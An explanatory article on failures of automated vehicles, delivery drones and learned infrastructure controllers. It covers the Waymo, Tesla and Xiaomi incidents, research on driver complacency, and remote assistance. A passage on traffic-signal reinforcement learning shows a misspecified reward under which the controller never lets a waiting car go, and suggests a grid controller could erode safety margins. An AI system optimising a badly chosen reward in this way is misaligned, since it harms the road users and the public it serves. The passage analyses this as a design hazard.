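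Human drivers commit most of the illegal school bus passes in Austin. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) puts the total for the school year in the thousands, and Waymo's safety chief cited more than 10,000 a year before the district's efforts to reduce them. Comparing Waymo's two dozen violations with that 10,000 doesn't show who drives better, because human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison needs violations per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the company has publicly said only that there are "thousands" a week nationwide.

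On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. It closed its first evaluation in favour of the new query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The fix did not end the problem, since most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing it. That majority does not show that the fix made things worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then, and the period after the fix was longer. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation does not always lead to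 a citation.

NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 and has released only preliminary facts. CBS News reports that the work could take 12 to 14 months, which would put a finding of probable cause in early 2027. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could take up to 24 months.

### Construction zones and red lights

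Roadworks can close a lane that was open the day before, and the only evidence may be a row of cones or a sign on a ramp. In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures.

Then, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. According to The Washington Times (2026), passenger Elliot Slade said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. His account fits a system that had difficulty handling traffic and cones at once, but it doesn't show whether the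 system gave the construction zone too little priority or failed to recognise it. The Phoenix cases look more like recognition failures, which better priorities alone would not have prevented.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. All driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo reported that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June, about a month earlier than the date in Hubbard's account, which focuses on California.

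The line between recognising and deciding is also unclear in NHTSA's investigation of Teslas that broke traffic laws. The investigation, which the agency announced in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes 58 reports of behaviour such as running red lights and changing lanes against the direction of traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to review how the software behaves at railway crossings.

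Some owners complained that the software misread the signal, and others that the car did not stop fully for a red light. Misreading the signal is a perception error, while failing to stop fully may be a bad decision. Investigators may find it hard to tell which occurred when the software has an end-to-end design, as Tesla's recent versions do. NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation and can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety.

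### Reaction and caution near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

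If the model is right, the car reacted very well. But the comparison assumes a human driver starting at the same speed in the same place, so it doesn't account for how fast a careful driver would have been going. The SUV hid the girl until she ran out, and no perception system could have detected her before then. A careful driver chooses a speed that allows for people who may be out of sight, and there were plenty of reasons to expect some. It was drop-off time, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the Waymo had just let out a passenger in front of the school.

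With the same braking distance, a car travelling at just under 16 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before the point of impact. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with each metre. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. The attentive human driver Waymo imagined would also have stopped in time at 12 mph, if both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared and the human takes between half a second and a second to react. Both results hold only if the girl would have been in the same place when the slower car arrived, which is uncertain because she was running.

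NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. At the braking rate above, the car would have started to brake about 8 metres beyond the 15 mph zone, which is enough room to accelerate gently from 15 mph to 17.

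Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos, unlike many human drivers, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have injured the girl more severely. The Waymo may therefore have done better than a typical driver but worse than a very careful one. Choosing which driver should be the standard requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

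On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB is investigating the same crash and still listed its investigation as ongoing in April in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

### One fault in every car

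Waymo estimated that the school-bus, flooding and construction-zone faults were each present in 100 percent of the cars recalled for that fault. One human driver's misunderstanding of a bus signal does not spread overnight to 3,000 others. Seven Waymos in the Bay Area made the same mistake in a single day, and many Waymos blocked streets at once during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

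Updates introduce some of these faults, while others go unnoticed for years. The school-bus fault appeared with a release in which Waymo had changed the prediction software. The construction-zone and flooding recalls cover software going back to March 2022, so the weaknesses may have been there for four years before road and weather conditions exposed them.

Faults also appear sooner in a large fleet. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 days of driving by one car would take nearly three years on average to appear in a single test car, but would appear about three times a day in a fleet of 3,067 cars. But those cars are carrying passengers among other road users. A company can expose fewer people to faults by releasing new software to a few cars first, but then a rare fault takes longer to appear and a needed fix takes longer to reach the whole fleet.

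Fixes spread in the same way. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could update every one affected by the school-bus fault in 12 days without asking owners to visit a garage. On the day of the flooding incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This required no new software, and its engineers meanwhile worked on a permanent remedy.

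A fix corrects only the fault that engineers have identified. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix incidents dealt with closures planned in advance, but a month later its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. The school-bus update changed how the car ranked two rules, but in January a car passed a bus because a person gave it a wrong answer.

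## Human supervision as a safeguard

Driver assistance relies on the driver to catch the software's errors. Engineers can treat the driver as another component of the system, whose inputs are the view through the windscreen and any alerts from the car. The driver needs time to respond and sometimes does not respond at all.

Human supervision would be a powerful safeguard if supervisors missed errors at a fixed rate, but they may pay less attention as the software improves. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the driver misses one error in 100. Together they fail once in 100,000 hours. If engineers make the software ten times better and the driver stays as attentive, they fail once in a million hours. But if the driver now sees so few errors that he pays less attention and misses one in ten, they still fail once in 100,000 hours, and the car is no safer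 than before.

### Why attention fades

People monitor a machine less closely the more reliably it works, an effect researchers call automation complacency. In the example above, someone who drives for an hour a day would meet a dangerous error about once in three years before the improvement and about once in 27 years after it. Nearly every time the driver checks the road, the car is driving safely, so looking at a phone seems harmless.

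*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simplified flight simulator. An automatic system watched the engine gauges while the participants steered, managed fuel, and tried to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33 percent of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 percent when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch did well in either case, so the lapses seem to come from both trust and competing tasks, which for a driver could include using a phone.

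Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested 106 drivers on a test track in cars that drove themselves very reliably under supervision. After half an hour, the car in front swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. They may have been slower to step in because a test track feels safer than a motorway, but the result means that a camera can confirm where drivers are looking but not whether they are ready to act.

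### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the interval between an alert, or the appearance of a hazard, and the driver taking control. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control at 70 mph. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally longer when they had been reading. They faced no danger and had no reason to hurry, so the longest times would be misleading for an emergency. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives an average of 2.3 seconds for responding to an urgent alert, a figure it attributes to NHTSA. However, an average doesn't show how long the slow responses take, and these matter most in a fleet of millions.

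At 116 km/h, a car covers 32.2 metres every second. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 74 metres to stop.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64 m | 139 m |
| 4 seconds | 129 m | 203 m |
| 8 seconds | 258 m | 332 m |

An industry source quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* says that a common type of camera-based perception has a range of about 100 metres on a motorway, with reliability dropping sharply beyond 60. At motorway speed, a driver whose car first detects a stationary obstacle at 100 metres has 0.8 seconds to react and still stop. If the car detects it at 60 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h even with instant full braking. A driver who waits for the alert will therefore usually be too late. Supervision works only if the driver sees the hazard before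 the car detects it, which requires watching the road as closely as if there were no assistance.

### Mountain View and Tongling

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a software engineer was driving to work in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. At 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit lane. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated towards the 75 mph he had set. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died in hospital. He would probably have survived if the state had replaced the barrier's crash cushion, which an earlier collision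 had crushed.

The driver neither braked nor steered, and a game was open on his phone. He had corrected what was apparently the same error at the same place on 27 February and 19 March, each time within two seconds. He knew about the weakness, having texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". On the day he died, he had almost three times as long to react. Phone logs show the game in use during his commute every day that week, including Monday the 19th, when he caught the error he missed on Friday.

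The alerts did little to prevent this. Autopilot inferred attention from the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel, and it detected no such force for 34 percent of the time it was active on that trip. It gave two visual alerts and one audible one, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. On such a road the software waited three minutes before its first alert, during which a car at 65 mph would travel 5.2 kilometres.

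In the crash near Tongling, China, on 29 March 2025, the driver responded quickly but had little time. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h at night, with its motorway assistance on, when it came to roadworks that closed its lane. According to the company timeline that Carscoops reproduces, the car gave an obstacle warning and began to brake at 10:44:24 p.m., and one second later the driver took control. She steered left and pressed the brake to 31 percent, then 38 percent. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h and caught fire, killing all three students on board.

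Reports differ on the time between alert and impact: TechNode gives no more than three seconds, while KrASIA gives two in one passage and about four in another. If it was four seconds, the car was roughly 90 metres from the barrier when the driver took control, and full braking could just have stopped it. If it was two, she had about 30 metres, and the car would still have hit the barrier at close to 90 km/h under full braking. Chinese government guidelines published the previous September suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. At 116 km/h, the system would have to detect the obstacle from 322 metres away to give that much warning.

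There were earlier signs of inattention. *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025) reports that the car had warned the driver that her hands appeared to be off the wheel. An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the car did. But according to TechNode, Xiaomi's emergency braking, the last safeguard, was not meant to respond to barriers because doing so could cause false alarms. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* reports the regulator's finding that the assistance was deficient in recognising, warning of and handling hazards in some extreme situations. The regulator thus treated the software as part of the problem even though Chinese rules make the driver responsible.

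### Deaths in 2026 and the meaning of "engaged"

Investigators know much less about some recent American deaths. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla Model Y crossed the central strip of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, hit a tree and then collided head-on with a Chevrolet, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman, aged 68. Tesla reported to NHTSA that its assistance system was "Verified Engaged". According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*, this label means only that the system was active at some point in the last 30 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 65 mph covers almost 900 metres in that time, and the driver may have taken over at any point in that distance.

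The window is wide so that it includes crashes in which the system steered into danger and handed back control a second before impact. As a result, the label also includes crashes in which the software did nothing wrong. Tesla used the same label after a Model X left the road in Naples, Florida, on 30 September and hit a traffic-light pole, killing a 50-year-old passenger. The company told the regulator that it had video, telematics and data from the car's event recorder, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*. Citing confidential business information, Tesla withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating domain. The public record does not show whether supervision failed in either case, or whether there was anything for the driver to correct.

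A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that even detailed records may not settle whether the driver or the system was in control. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction at the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that the assistance system had been on (Jacobs, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*). Three days later, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way.

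NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account, states that a Tesla driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Fortune (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, and Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* states that the acceleration disabled the software. But the NTSB's term "overrode" leaves open whether the software was still steering. In the older Autopilot, a driver could press the accelerator to exceed the set speed without switching the system off.

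The pedal data also do not show why he pressed it. According to Engadget, he said he switched the system on while changing the music and then "passed out". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla. If he did lose consciousness, his foot caused the acceleration, but it is still unclear whether a car that monitors its driver should obey a fully pressed accelerator on a street that is about to end. If he was awake and pressed the accelerator by mistake or on purpose, the software may have had little to do with the crash. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

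### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers monitor drivers' attention because they know it lapses. The steering-wheel sensor used in Mountain View is a poor measure of attention because a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking. The sensor could also miss a light grip, while pressing a button on the wheel was enough to reset the timer. The NTSB judged it ineffective after investigating four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019. The drivers had stopped paying attention in all four.

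After the crash, Tesla shortened the delays before its alerts. At 90 mph, the first alert now came after 10 seconds without a detected hand, during which the car travels a quarter of a mile. But NHTSA had found that most of the crashes it examined gave the driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. A hands-off timer can therefore rarely warn of a particular crash. At best, it makes drivers more attentive in general, so they are already watching when a danger appears. A 2015 NHTSA study provides some evidence that early alerts do this. Drivers alerted after two seconds of inattention were more attentive than those alerted after seven.

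Cameras that track the driver's face and eyes come closer to measuring attention. General Motors had one in a 2018 Cadillac, and Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera since 2024. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, the monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. People have reportedly fooled the camera with dolls' heads. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. His statement is the main evidence so far, but if the car's records confirm it, both the perception system and the driver monitoring failed.

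Regulators have already tried once to improve driver monitoring. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, but released software that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks and could suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed the underlying investigation in April 2024, it had counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

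NHTSA immediately opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because updated cars had crashed too and the agency's own tests of them had raised doubts. Owners also had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Even good monitoring would prevent only some crashes, so crashes after an update do not by themselves show that it failed. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare the rate of such crashes per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update.

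### Misuse or design

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. It told the NTSB that limits on the operating domain do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. It also said that Autopilot is safe on many kinds of road as long as the driver stays attentive. The facts of individual crashes often support this view. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features, and the Mountain View driver had already experienced the fault that killed him. Investigators also see a biased sample, because nobody investigates the errors that drivers notice and correct.

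The NTSB answered that Tesla had built a system "designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse of the system". If many drivers are bound to lose concentration, a manufacturer can plan for it, as it would for a sensor that sometimes fails. For example, it can shorten the delay before an alert or prevent the software from switching on where it does not work well. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to introduce such limits and better monitoring, and all but Tesla replied.

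Marketing also shapes what drivers expect. Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla has offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but has kept the old name in the United States. Digital Trends reports that when someone asked Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using the system, he replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state. The problem extends beyond Tesla. The mother of the driver in the Tongling crash told a Chinese news outlet that her daughter had assured her the technology "was proven", according to KrASIA.

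Both readings can be correct about the same crash. The NTSB's probable cause for Mountain View includes Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction and overreliance, with Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. A Florida jury likewise divided responsibility for a 2019 crash. The design reading is more useful for judging supervision as a safeguard. Private owners have stopped paying attention, and so did Uber's employee in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road, so telling people to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem. Better monitoring should help, but its benefit is probably limited, because the test-track drivers hit an object they were looking at.

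### Remote assistance

A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board, but it can get help over a mobile network in two ways. In remote driving, a person steers the car from a distance, so any delay in the connection adds to the person's reaction time. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 7 metres during half a second of extra delay. In remote assistance, which Waymo mainly uses, the car keeps driving itself and a worker answers a question or suggests a path. The car can stop while it waits for the answer, so a slow response usually blocks a lane rather than causing a collision.

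A wrong answer from remote staff is more dangerous than a slow one. In Austin, a worker's mistake led a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California roughly 162,000 times in the third quarter of 2026. If they were wrong once in 1,000 times, a rate assumed here for illustration, they would have given about 160 wrong answers, or nearly two a day. Most would probably be harmless, but a worker who sees the scene only through the car's cameras may be unable to correct an error caused by glare or an obstructed view.

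Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The Cruise car in San Francisco started to pull over without waiting for human approval, and the Waymo at the flooded road drove on although it had detected the water. Remote staff cannot prevent such errors unless the designers make the car stop and request guidance, but a car that does this too often will hold up traffic.

Finally, a small staff can serve a large fleet only while requests arrive at different times. California's requests came to about 73 an hour on average. If each took a minute, one or two workers could handle them at that rate. But if 1,000 cars sent requests at once, 50 workers would need 20 minutes to answer them all. Something like this happened in San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, but that some sent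 requests for staff to confirm it was safe, and that the surge created a backlog that added to the congestion.

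## Drones and city infrastructure

A robotaxi can stop while it waits for remote staff to answer a question, but a drone in the air has to keep flying and can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Cutting the motors makes a drone harmless on the ground, but doing so in flight can make it crash.

### Flying without a safe stop

Weight limits how much safety equipment a drone can carry, whereas an extra radar makes little difference to a car. According to documents from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg) and has a maximum take-off weight of 83.2 pounds, including a package of up to 5 pounds. Adding a one-pound spare sensor would therefore mean reducing the weight of the package or the battery.

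Drones also depend more on satellite positioning than road vehicles do, since they have no lane markings to follow. Buildings can block or reflect the satellite signals, and an attacker can jam or fake them. Motion sensors can fill in when reception is lost, but only briefly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by 90 metres after one minute (half of 0.05 × 60²).

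Most of a drone's flight control uses classical methods. The PID controller keeps the aircraft level, a statistical filter combines readings from the position and motion sensors, and the route is usually programmed in advance. Engineers use machine learning mainly for perception. The MK30 relies on its perception system for what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the drone changes from forward to vertical flight, scans its surroundings and descends to a clear spot. This is the closest equivalent to a car pulling over, but it requires the motors and perception system to work after something else has already gone wrong.

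Learned controllers can also fly the whole aircraft, at least in a laboratory. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and raced it against three human champions through a course of gates. The policy used only the drone's own camera and motion sensors, and it won 15 of 25 races. However, the course was indoors and known in advance, and the only consequence of hitting a gate was losing a race. The result is therefore little evidence of how a drone would handle an unmapped cable over a residential area.

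### Amazon's drone crashes

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had begun its landing sequence when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). The same happened to the second at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, explains that false lidar readings had indicated to the software that the drones were on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

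Accounts differ on the weather. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Both accounts implicate the update but not a learned component.

The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors unless a switch had also failed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented the crashes, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the missing sensors. The company later changed the MK30's software to combine several inputs, as the MK27's had, so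 that one errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident.

Two months later, Amazon tested the contingent landing. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the hovering MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but struck the cart on the way down. After landing, it took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed.

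The crash in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 happened during commercial flights. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles from rooftops every morning and around midday. That day they scanned at 06:58 and found none. Between 07:30 and 08:00, a construction crew raised a mobile crane to about 197 feet, roughly the height of the planned route. A drone hit it at 09:49, according to the copy of the investigators' factual report at NTSB Reports (2025). The sky was clear and visibility was 10 miles, so weather does not explain why a drone with an onboard perception system flew into a stationary crane. The report gives no probable cause.

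A second drone then hit the same crane. The first drone's data stopped at 09:49:03, and the second left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, according to flight records in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025). Amazon had more than seven minutes to keep the second drone on the ground. A rule that suspends a route whenever a drone on it stops transmitting would have prevented the second collision even without better perception, though it would also ground drones for harmless radio faults. Both batteries burned, and Gizmodo cites a report that one person was examined for smoke inhalation. Amazon resumed flights within days and added visual inspections for cranes, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

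Cables are a harder problem because they are thin and hang close to houses. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, and made a contingency landing. A year later, another hit a fibre-optic cable after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage, tangled in power lines, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt in either accident. Both drones had descended and released their packages before hitting the cables on the way up, which suggests that their software didn't adequately check the departure path. According to Betz (2026) in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, the FAA has opened an investigation into the Michigan crash, so that explanation may prove wrong.

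The worst injury in these accident records involved drones that were following programmed paths and used no machine learning. On 21 December 2024, a light show of 500 small drones over a lake in Orlando, Florida, went wrong at take-off, and one drone struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the drones the file with the final flight paths and had rotated the show by 7 degrees. According to the final report, as summarised in FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the flight area was 59 feet out of place, and the pilot had not updated the virtual fence meant to keep the drones away from spectators. He lost control of 43 drones. Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, agreed that its staff had not followed its procedures.

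That drone weighed about a kilogram and hit the boy at about 45 mph, with a kinetic energy of roughly 200 joules. An MK30 that loses power at 66 metres has about 23,000 joules of potential energy. Even if air resistance absorbed two thirds of that, the drone would hit the ground with nearly 40 times the energy of the Orlando impact. Both Pendleton drones fell on a closed test range.

### A traffic signal that learns

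A conventional traffic signal follows a timetable or extends a green light while cars keep passing over a detector. To control the signal with reinforcement learning instead, engineers have to define a state, an action and a reward. The state might be the number of cars queuing on each approach, which direction has the green light, and for how long. The action, chosen every five seconds, is to keep the light or change it. The reward might be minus the number of cars waiting, so that a shorter queue scores higher.

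The controller stores an estimate, for each state and action, of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × best estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for changing the light in some state is −50. The controller changes it, and five seconds later 12 cars are waiting, so the reward is −12. If the best estimate for the new state is −30, the sum in the brackets is −12 − 27 + 50 = 11, and the estimate rises to −48.9. Over many simulated steps, the estimates settle, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. A real junction has too many states for a table, so a neural network usually supplies the estimates.

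This reward can leave a car waiting forever. Suppose one car is waiting on a side street beside a busy main road. Each step it waits adds a penalty of 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the total penalty for waiting forever is 10. Letting it out would hold up, say, ten cars for three steps, for a penalty of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The best-scoring policy therefore never lets the car out. Designers can set a maximum waiting time or penalise long waits more heavily, but only if they anticipate the problem. Pedestrians are even worse off if neither the state nor the reward includes them.

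A traffic-signal controller that uses machine learning can cause delays more easily than collisions. Engineers normally fix the minimum green time and the length of the yellow light, and the learned part only chooses among permitted signal combinations. In American signal cabinets, a separate device monitors the lights and switches the intersection to flashing red if conflicting directions get a green light at the same time. People may still cross on red if they wait too long.

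Most published results on traffic signals that use machine learning come from simulators. El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad (2013) simulated 59 junctions in downtown Toronto and cut the average delay by 27 percent when each signal learned on its own, and by 39 percent when neighbouring signals coordinated. Some learned controllers run real junctions. For example, the British company Vivacity began using reinforcement learning to control junctions in Greater Manchester in 2020. No public register lists such signals, so their number is unknown, though it is probably small. No independent trial has established how much they reduce delay in service.

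There is better field evidence for Surtrac, which computes signal plans from detected traffic and does not use reinforcement learning. In a trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, it cut travel times by about a quarter. Adaptive signals can therefore work well on real streets, but it is an open question whether reinforcement learning improves on good planning there.

### Power grids and water

For a power grid controller, the state is the load on each line and the output of each power station, the actions are switching lines or changing output, and the reward penalises overloads and blackouts. The French grid operator RTE has run the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions for such controllers on simulated grids.

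Grids need spare capacity, and a controller trained with a badly chosen reward can learn to use it up. Suppose three equal lines share a load of 180 megawatts, so that each carries 60, and each can carry up to 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 90 each, and protective switches disconnect them because they are overloaded. Grid operators guard against this by planning for the loss of any single component, which here would cap the total load at 160 megawatts. If a controller is rewarded for cheap power and line failures were rare in its training, it has no incentive to stay below that cap.

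In water systems, the state would be tank levels and pressures, and the actions would be pump speeds and valve positions. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulation too. The best-documented learned controller of large industrial plant is probably the one that cools some of Google's data centres. DeepMind's *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts which settings will use the least energy. The local control system checks each recommendation against limits set by the operators before carrying it out, and staff can return to conventional control at any time. DeepMind's own figure for the average energy saving is about 30 percent. An overheated server hall endangers fewer people than contaminated water or a blackout.

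Security agencies recommend a similar arrangement in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies issued in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. In this non-binding guidance, the agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that each use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to run the plant safely if the AI fails. They advise against leaving safety decisions to large language models. They also prefer designs that send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network.

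### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road.

This could happen without any part of Waymo's system breaking. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo told the state regulator that when a car sends its remote staff a confirmation request, it waits for an answer. This caution is sensible for one dark signal on an ordinary day, but that Saturday 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and the staff could not keep up with the requests.

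San Francisco used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The stoppages total at least 53 hours, with roughly one for every four dark signals the fleet crossed. City officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos. The company acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

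According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge of requests also delayed answers on its hotline for police and firefighters, who often end up moving disabled robotaxis themselves. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also took down mobile networks. Waymo blames the backlog of requests and has not said how much lost connections contributed. Either way, this was a common-cause failure like those engineers worry about with paired sensors, but on the scale of a city. A single fire increased the demand for remote help and threatened the connection needed to provide it.

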